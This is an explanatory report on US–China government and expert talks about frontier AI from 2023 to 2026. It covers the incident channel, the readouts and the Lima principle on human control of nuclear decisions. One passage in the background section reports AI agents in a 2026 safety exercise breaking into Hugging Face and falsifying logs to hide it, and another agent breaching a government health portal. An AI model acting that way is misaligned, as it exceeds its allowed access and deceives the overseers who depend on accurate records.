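# US–China talks on frontier AI since 2024: whether competition and restraint can coexist

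## Background: frontier AI and cooperation between rivals

The United States and China are rivals that together host the vast majority of the world's leading artificial intelligence companies. Both governments want to be ahead in AI, but both also say the technology is dangerous, and in 2026 they resumed official talks about it. Can two states race to build a technology and also limit its dangers? Enemies did something like this with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and people who think about AI diplomacy draw heavily on that period, sometimes with more confidence than the history supports.

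### Frontier AI and why states want it

The talks concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. China is listed among the countries that nominated advisers, but the United States is not. A model at the frontier in early 2025 is well behind it by the end of 2026, so the models covered by any promise about "frontier AI" keep changing.

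This generality is also why governments care. A model that writes a company's software can also search a foreign network for a way in. When the American company Anthropic built a model named Mythos, people in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, banks and hospitals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The stakes are also economic. American and Chinese experts who met in Beijing in October 2025 agreed that both countries view AI as a core source of future competitiveness, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Washington has an "AI Action Plan" that calls for American technological dominance, and Beijing has an "AI Plus" programme for its economy. *Promising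 Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) lists this belief in the importance of leadership as an obstacle to cooperation, but also finds historical evidence that rivals can maintain a dialogue.

### Dangers that cross borders

Some of the dangers come from people who answer to no government. Both powers worry about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. The evidence for this is suggestive, not conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out in testing that the models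 would help novices make biological weapons, but the tests did not show that they would. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, since AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools.

Another risk is accidents, the most extreme of which is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports both incidents. The Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*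 (September 2026) that an open Chinese model helped contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face. People did stop them, so this was an accident and not a lasting loss of control, although a test at one company had reached someone else's computers.

The danger most specific to rivals is that one will mistake an AI malfunction for a military attack. An AI system might issue a false warning of attack, or take a hostile action in another country's network that nobody ordered. The affected government may have minutes to decide whether it is under attack, and Xiao fears that it will assume so where trust is low. Xiao gives no case in which this has happened.

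### The vocabulary of the talks

A readout is a government's own published summary of a diplomatic meeting. Two governments' readouts of the same meeting often differ in ways that matter. After a summit in May 2026, both governments used the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and found that Beijing tied the phrase to respect for its "core interests" and called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, while the White House did not mention Taiwan.

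In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, a name reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's State Council called the talks an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both passages, which match almost word for word apart from the name. Most people in the field use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than humans at nearly everything, but the Trump administration has made it the official word for AI in general. Someone who read only the American text might therefore think the two presidents had set up talks about a kind of AI that does not yet exist.

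Track 1 means talks between governments. Track 2 means unofficial talks between experts, such as the October 2025 meeting in Beijing, where former officials, academics and people from industry spoke off the record. Their "consensus agreement" is a list of recommendations that binds neither government. The participants thought that Track 2 had often become the only working venue for serious exchange. This may be true, but they were not neutral, since they were taking part in Track 2 themselves. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outsiders. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a meeting of Chinese government agencies and think tanks with the Asia Society, an American non-profit.

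A confidence-building measure is a modest step that lowers the risk that rivals will misread each other, without limiting weapons or technology. Xiao proposes, for example, that each government name emergency contact points for AI. A binding agreement goes further by creating a legal duty, usually through a treaty, while a non-binding one only states what the parties intend. A red line is an act or capability that the parties declare unacceptable in all circumstances. It needs precise wording, which is difficult because even basic terms differ between the two languages. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and the experts in Beijing noted that it does not correspond exactly to what Americans mean by "AI security".

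### The security dilemma

Even if both governments fear an accident, it is hard for them to agree. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority stands above states to make and enforce law, so each has to look after itself, and much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. This security dilemma can arise even when no state intends harm.

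Jervis's example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. But a navy that could do that could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right to see the German fleet as an anti-British instrument, but overlooked what the Germans saw, that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

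Misunderstanding makes things worse, because a government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that everyone else knows it too, and so takes any objection as a sign of bad intentions. Offers of restraint meet similar suspicion. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit some capability as "a trap". This is an American's account of Chinese motives, but it is what one would expect from Jervis's argument.

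The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones and whether attack is easier than defence. When defence is distinct and strong, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. Frontier AI is hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A model that finds software flaws can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them, and a rival counting data centres by satellite cannot tell how the models will be used. It is unsettled whether AI favours attack or defence overall.

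Jervis also described ways to reduce the problem. Inspection can relieve immediate worries, and the parties can split one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a cheat gains little at each step and the other side finds out before it has lost much. This is a large part of the case for starting with a small step such as a contact point.

The theory explains rivalry between states that would settle for safety, but it explains less if one of them wants supremacy, and a plan for technological dominance could be read as a sign of that aim. Jervis also warned that leaders can overapply the theory's lesson, as British statesmen did in the 1930s when, with 1914 in mind, they treated Hitler as an insecure defender of the status quo.

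### Arms control between enemies

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin based their definition of arms control on the claim that the military relationship between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Defining Arms Control*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway.

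Schelling had set out the reasoning in a 1960 essay, which *Daedalus* republished as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005). A gain for the Russians, Schelling wrote, is not necessarily a loss for the Americans, because both can lose. If each side would gain an advantage by striking first, each has a reason to hurry in a crisis and knows that the other does too, so war becomes more likely even though neither wants it. Both would be better off without that advantage, and with less risk of false alarms or of a third party dragging them into a war. Cooperation of this kind does not require trust, and Schelling suspected that pretending to trust each other would get in the way. Schelling recalled ancient despots who exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass while hating each other.

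Schelling and Halperin's new idea was that the superpowers had a common interest in military policy itself, where their conflict seemed sharpest. Even hardened cold warriors already accepted that the two sides could negotiate about some things. Schelling and Halperin also regarded arms control as part of sound defence policy, not a substitute for it. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, calls these the two postulates of the field. A state may therefore want its enemy to be better protected. Around 1960, some American analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. The AI counterpart would be for the United States and China each to have an interest in the other's laboratories being well secured.

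It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. The historian Francis Gavin points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that Schelling's own advice was not always stabilising. In a memo of July 1961, Schelling told President Kennedy that any nuclear weapons used over Berlin should serve to raise the risk to the Soviets and to bargain, and that destroying targets was incidental. The United States pursued stability and coercion at the same time. Jervis credited the arms control successes of the Gorbachev years mainly to change inside the Soviet Union, and only secondarily to clever ideas.

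Both Cold War superpowers knew roughly what a nuclear war would do to them, but Washington and Beijing have had no such common picture of an AI disaster. People who attended the official talks in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry. That gap has narrowed. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that a Chinese standards committee now lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments among the risks of AI.

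### Four kinds of restraint

An "agreement on AI" between the United States and China can mean any of four things, and much of the argument comes from confusing them.

A shared principle is a joint statement of how things ought to be, such as the November 2024 agreement between the US and Chinese presidents that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more loosely, as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That would be a much broader promise, because command and control also includes the systems that warn of an attack and carry messages, which the principle does not cover.

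Rivals can exchange information without either limiting what it builds. The channel for AI incidents that the US and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 is one such exchange. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, but that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that sharing carries risks even in joint safety research, and that these risks vary with the area of research.

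A limit on use lets a state keep a tool but bars certain uses of it. During the Second World War, the armies in Europe held stocks of poison gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. For AI, the experts who met in Beijing recommended that neither country conduct cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.

A limit on development restricts what a state may build or test. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed document or inspections, and each would probably have resumed if the other had. The closest idea in AI is pacing, which means slowing or coordinating frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and other American executives argued in 2026 that pacing may become necessary.

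The kind of restraint does not depend on its legal form. The test moratorium limited development without any written text, and a treaty could contain only a principle. The kinds differ mainly in how much a government has to give up. Endorsing a principle requires little, but limiting development could mean losing the lead, so each rival would want proof that the other was also holding back. The passages on AI that the two governments published in September 2026 promise talks and notice of incidents but do not limit what either country may build.

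There are four main views on what the two governments should do. One is that the United States should secure its lead first and treat any bargain with China as secondary. Another is that the two sides should share safety methods without bargaining over anything else. A third is that both countries should agree to limits on dangerous uses of frontier AI, or on its development. The fourth is the Chinese government's position, which calls for keeping AI under human control and objects to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

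## The official talks from 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese presidents met six times between November 2023 and 5 December 2026. Over the same period, their officials held only two confirmed sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The rest of the record consists of a few sentences in readouts and politicians' remarks to reporters. The readouts deserve more weight, because a government can disown a politician's remark more easily than a sentence it has published.

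### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to talks on AI on 15 November 2023, at an estate in Woodside, California, during the week of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the White House readout, both leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through government talks. The Chinese readout listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among several new or revived channels but did not mention risk, which left room for the talks to cover other subjects, such as chips. Days earlier the South China Morning Post had reported that the two presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but neither readout contained that pledge.

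The first session took six months to arrange. Jake Sullivan and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, met in Bangkok in January 2024 and aimed to hold it in the spring. Biden and Xi spoke by telephone on 2 April. Both governments reported afterwards that the AI talks would go ahead and that the presidents had disagreed about technology. Xi complained of American measures against Chinese trade and technology, and Biden replied that the United States would continue to prevent others from using advanced American technology to undermine its security.

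American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign-policy officials led by Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Brookings says this caused the discussion to veer into politics and trade. The two governments' readouts fit this account. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected sternly to American restrictions on their AI industry. Brookings also says the meeting focused on military applications, but both readouts describe a broader exchange about AI risks and how to govern them.

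Brookings attributes the trouble to the choice of delegates and warns that it could happen again. But China may have sent diplomats because it wanted to discuss technology restrictions, which Xi had complained about six weeks earlier. If so, having both sides send engineers would have improved the discussion of testing models but left the Chinese complaint unresolved.

The Geneva talks produced no agreement and no date for another session. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese side wrote of holding a second round at a suitable time, but none took place before Biden left office. The two countries cooperated a little better at the United Nations. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in the General Assembly in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity that July.

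Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, again around an APEC summit. Both governments said in their readouts that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should develop military AI prudently. This is still the most specific commitment on AI that both governments have put in writing, though it is narrow and neither side offered a way to check it. The two leaders reached it two months before Biden's term ended, outside the Geneva channel, which had met only once.

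### The gap and the Busan summit

For 28 months after Geneva, the two governments held no official session on AI. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the trade war that spring came to dominate the relationship. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met repeatedly during 2025 to negotiate over tariffs, and the AI talks eventually became part of this trade channel.

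Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a tariff truce. According to the Chinese readout, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with fighting telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House fact sheet that followed covered fentanyl, rare earths, soybeans and tariffs, but did not list AI cooperation as an outcome. Beijing was willing to mention the subject, but the two presidents announced no decision on it.

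### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the first visit by an American president since 2017. Chinese scholars had hoped for more than a restart of talks. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) discussed whether the meeting could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and managing risk.

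The published outcomes were mostly about subjects other than AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with an agreement to build a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. Bessent talked on American television about a board of trade and a board of investment, according to Sinocism's *Trump meets Xi*.

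The agreement on AI became public on 19 May, four days after the visit ended, when Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question at a daily briefing. He said the two presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date or agenda for the dialogue and does not name the officials who would lead it. The agreement was very close to the one Biden and Xi had reached in Woodside two and a half years before.

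It was also unclear which channel would handle such a dialogue. Liu observed after the summit that the new Board of Trade was for "non-sensitive goods", which excluded AI, advanced chips and military technology. The governments assigned AI to the trade negotiators rather than reviving the diplomatic channel of 2024.

### New York, September 2026

The two trade teams held their eighth round of consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) appeared on 21 September, so the AI session most likely took place on the first or second day. On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue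 on AI*.

The claim holds only with that qualification, because the officials who met in Geneva in 2024 were also holding a government dialogue on AI. Some accounts err in the opposite direction. *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, puts the inaugural talks in November and attributes this to the American administration. But the White House wrote of the "next exchange" in November, which implies that one had already taken place.

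The commerce ministry gave more detail on 28 September, in a statement reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry said that Bessent and He Lifeng, as the lead trade negotiators, would set up an AI dialogue. They had held its first session and exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI, and would convene the next session before the end of November.

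This arrangement fixed the mismatch of 2024, because each side now sent its chief economic negotiator, but the talks lost technical depth. Neither Bessent nor He has a background in AI research, and nothing published about the session names the technical staff who attended. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent indicated that later sessions might discuss the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, and protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control. Neither country needs to blame the other for these dangers, which may be why Bessent chose them.

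Bessent also disclosed that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Fortune). Within days the proposal became part of the summit's results.

### Washington, 24–25 September 2026

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. Each government then published its own list of results. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit late on 25 September, Washington time, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on the 26th.

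The American and Chinese texts each have three sentences on AI, covering the dialogue, the time of the next exchange and the incident channel. They use different names for the dialogue, "SI" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese, and differ slightly over the date. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. A strict reader could take the American deadline to expire on 1 November, but the Chinese commerce ministry's phrase "before the end of November" suggests that both sides meant the same month.

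The two governments gave different accounts of whether the presidents had agreed on the name. The White House reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list has no such item. Trump himself claimed less than the White House, writing in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’* that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. When asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the old term in American official usage, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order presents as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". The name itself matters little, but the episode is a reason to treat later American claims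 of agreement with caution, because the Chinese government did not confirm this one when asked.

In the rest of their lists, the two governments highlighted different things for their publics. AI is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, after drug enforcement and before two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. Only the American list mentions Chinese purchases of coal and work on the supply of rare earths. Below its eight items, the Chinese ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum is separate from the AI incident channel, although a serious incident could involve both.

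The American text on strategic stability also changed, to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", where the May fact sheet had only fairness and reciprocity. Xi later said the longer formula gave the relationship new meaning. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi argued in the talks that the right course on AI was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". His objection to guarding against each other is presumably aimed at American export controls.

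### Trump's refusal and Bessent's proposal

Two days before the talks, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the talks, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy.

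Trump's objections to limits on American companies and to international control don't rule out a notification mechanism, which involves neither. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump after the summit saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that a leader does not "open it up" to a rival. He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half. Someone who believes the country has that lead can refuse every limit and still want China to call when a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American hospital's network.

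Still, the two positions are not fully consistent. Leaving matters "exactly where it is" rules out new arrangements, and the White House announced one the next day. Trump's claim that China shared the hands-off position is also hard to reconcile with what Xi said that afternoon. The most likely explanation is that Trump was speaking to American voters and companies about regulation, while Bessent was negotiating something too small to count as regulation. No document proves this, but it fits the administration's later behavior, when it kept the channel and continued to oppose international rules.

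Opinions of the summit differed mainly because commentators judged it by different standards. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, an AFP report published by CNA, describes a visit "marked more by pomp than substance" and suggests that the promise to keep talking was perhaps the biggest result for both sides. CBS News also found no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), ChinaFile's introduction to a discussion among China specialists, credits the summit with launching the AI dialogue and notes that it left the competition over technology unresolved. Guo Jiakun, speaking for the Chinese government, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance. In the same answer, he said the United Nations should have the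 central role, an idea Trump had just rejected in New York.

Neither country gave up anything in Washington, as the harsher critics point out. The more favorable judgments depend on the new bodies meeting and doing some work, and November was the first chance to see whether they would.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Neither subject had been in the September texts.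 Exchanging testing practices would be technical work of the kind the Geneva delegation had been picked for. In the same speech, Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming attended on the Chinese side. Xinhua's English readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The readout does not report that Trump accepted this view. According to the readout, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability, but it does not give the plan's contents.

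The Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), includes a call by Trump for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" that the English version omits. Xi's own remarks in the same report use the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Chinese officials thus repeated Trump's term when reporting his remarks but otherwise kept their own, as the foreign ministry had in September. Neither version mentions the incident channel, the exchange of testing methods or any new limit on AI.

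CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted on 20 November that the White House had yet to release a readout. The American account came instead from interviews and a press conference after the delegation flew home.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go much further than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but it does not appear in either Chinese readout. The omission looks odder because the two leaders and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that day that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. Perhaps Bessent was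 describing something the two presidents agreed on in conversation, rather than a text their governments had negotiated.

**Did the promised exchange take place?** No separate November session of the AI dialogue has been confirmed. The Korea Times guessed in September that the "next exchange" meant the Trump–Xi meeting itself, and Bessent's speech, which described the Shenzhen meeting as advancing the dialogue, supports that reading. Bessent planned to travel to Shenzhen and He Lifeng was in the room with Xi, so the two heads of the dialogue could easily have talked, but neither Chinese readout mentions a formal session. Beijing did publicise other meetings. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that on the day of the summit, the commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November.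 Most likely, the governments either folded the November exchange into the summit or let the date slip. If they folded it in, they barely kept their promise, since an hour between presidents who also had to discuss trade, Iran and Taiwan left little time to compare ways of testing models.

Trump said at the White House on 20 November that super intelligence "may be too super", and so "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that this was new from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. "Joint guardrails" could refer to the understanding on military decisions, to the September channel, or to rules that did not yet exist. Trump's wording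 suggests the last, because he spoke of something the two presidents were going to do, whereas Bessent spoke of something already agreed. Trump also told Fox News, in an interview quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not at the price of "trillions of dollars of value". The White House did not answer Frudd's request for more detail.

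Until one of the governments publishes something, "joint guardrails" is best understood as Trump's stated intention to negotiate. That is still a change from "leave it exactly where it is" eight weeks earlier. Trump now seems willing to make an arrangement with Xi, but he still opposes global rules, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. In Beijing, Global Times reported the remark about safeguards from American media, without confirmation from a Chinese official. It quoted the trade scholar Cui Fan, who thought Washington was looking for a model in which the two countries manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage.

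Asked on CNBC how the United States could work with China to restrain military AI and also win the AI race, Bessent called these "two very different" matters and insisted that America must stay ahead. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the presidents met.

Critics thought Xi had gained more than Trump from all three summits of 2026. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University argues that the meetings served the Chinese leadership's aim of stalling while it kept talking, and Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group judges that the United States gained nothing strategically. Both were judging the whole relationship, including Taiwan and trade. Their criticism is harder to defend on AI, because the United States had itself proposed the incident channel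 and had given up no chips or models for it. On that issue, it seems fairer to say that neither side had yet received anything it could use.

Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump had less room to carry out his promises because the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. As of 5 December, Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

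| Date | Place | What the two sides agreed on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside | To hold government talks | Written, in separate readouts |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Nothing; an exchange of views | Written, in separate readouts |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in both readouts |
| 30 October 2025 | Busan | Nothing specific; Xi named AI as a field for cooperation | Written, in the Chinese readout |
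| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | To hold an intergovernmental dialogue | Spoken, by a Chinese spokesman on 19 May |
| 20–23 September 2026 | New York and Washington | A dialogue under Bessent and He Lifeng; first session held | Chinese commerce ministry statements |
| 24–25 September 2026 | Washington | The SI/AI Dialogue, a further exchange in November and an incident channel | Written, in separate lists |
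| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions | Spoken, by Bessent on 20 November |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails", with no contents given | Spoken, by Trump on 20 November |

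## Human control of nuclear weapons and military AI

Biden and Xi reached a one-sentence agreement in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House (2024) readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's English version, shown beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, is identical except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. Two governments seldom publish sentences that match this closely unless they have negotiated the wording.

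The sentence does not mention AI and is connected to it only by appearing in a paragraph about AI. In the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, the statement is the last clause of a long sentence on AI governance, and its grammar is more ambiguous. A Chinese reader could take it to mean that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two countries should stand by a decision that humans control the weapons' use. The official English translation uses the first meaning.

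The American readout added in a second sentence that the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout omitted this, but a spokesperson's fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), included a close equivalent. Both governments have therefore endorsed this principle in writing, but it is so general that almost any weapons programme would comply with it.

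The Lima statement is political and creates no legal duty. Nobody signed a document. A treaty would normally define its terms, and in the United States it would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Either government can abandon the Lima principle by no longer repeating it, though this would do some harm to its reputation. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he replied "No, obviously not", according to the White House (2024) transcript.

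### How the two sides got there

Sullivan had been working towards such a statement since 2023, when he announced in a speech that the United States would seek a global accord. The accord would bar AI programs from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, Deccan Herald reported. Some experts expected agreement to be easy. Shortly before the Woodside summit, one told Breaking Defense (2023) that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree".

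Xi did not agree at Woodside. The two sides did not set up formal discussions of the question, and left Sullivan to keep talking with Wang Yi, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. The Lawfare article suggests that the American offer may have looked worthless because the United States had already made the same promise on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Distrust may have made the offer look even worse, since people tend to value a proposal less when an adversary makes it. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, adds that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would be going against Russia's position if it agreed.

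The scope of the promise may have mattered too. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 of the 100 countries present backed it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that China attended but did not sign. Two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

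Beijing may have objected to the words "all actions" all along. It may also have preferred to make the promise directly to an American president rather than at a conference hosted by an American ally. Sullivan told reporters, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," but would not say what had changed.

Other countries besides China also had reservations. In February 2023 a US draft of a political declaration on military AI included a clause on nuclear weapons based on a commitment the United States had made with Britain and France. The United States removed the clause before publishing the final version that November. According to Lawfare, the American official Bonnie Jenkins told the United Nations that many governments had welcomed the clause, but that the United States did not want it to stop others from endorsing the declaration.

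### What "the decision to use" covers

A nuclear launch comes at the end of a chain of steps. The people and machines that carry them out make up a country's nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The details are secret and differ between countries, but a response to an apparent attack goes roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Do the Lima words cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
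| Sensors | Satellites and radars detect heat or movement that might be missiles | Pick out possible launches from the background | No |
| Warning assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and how large it is | Combine the data and score the likelihood of an attack | No |
| Advice to the leader | Commanders and advisers describe the attack and the options | Summarise, rank the options, predict the enemy's response | No |
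| Decision | The leader orders the use of nuclear weapons, or waits | Choose in the leader's place | Yes |
| Transmission | Staff authenticate the order and send it to the forces | Check and route the message | No, if a human gave the order |
| Launch | Crews fire the weapons | Carry out the order without a crew | No, if a human gave the order |

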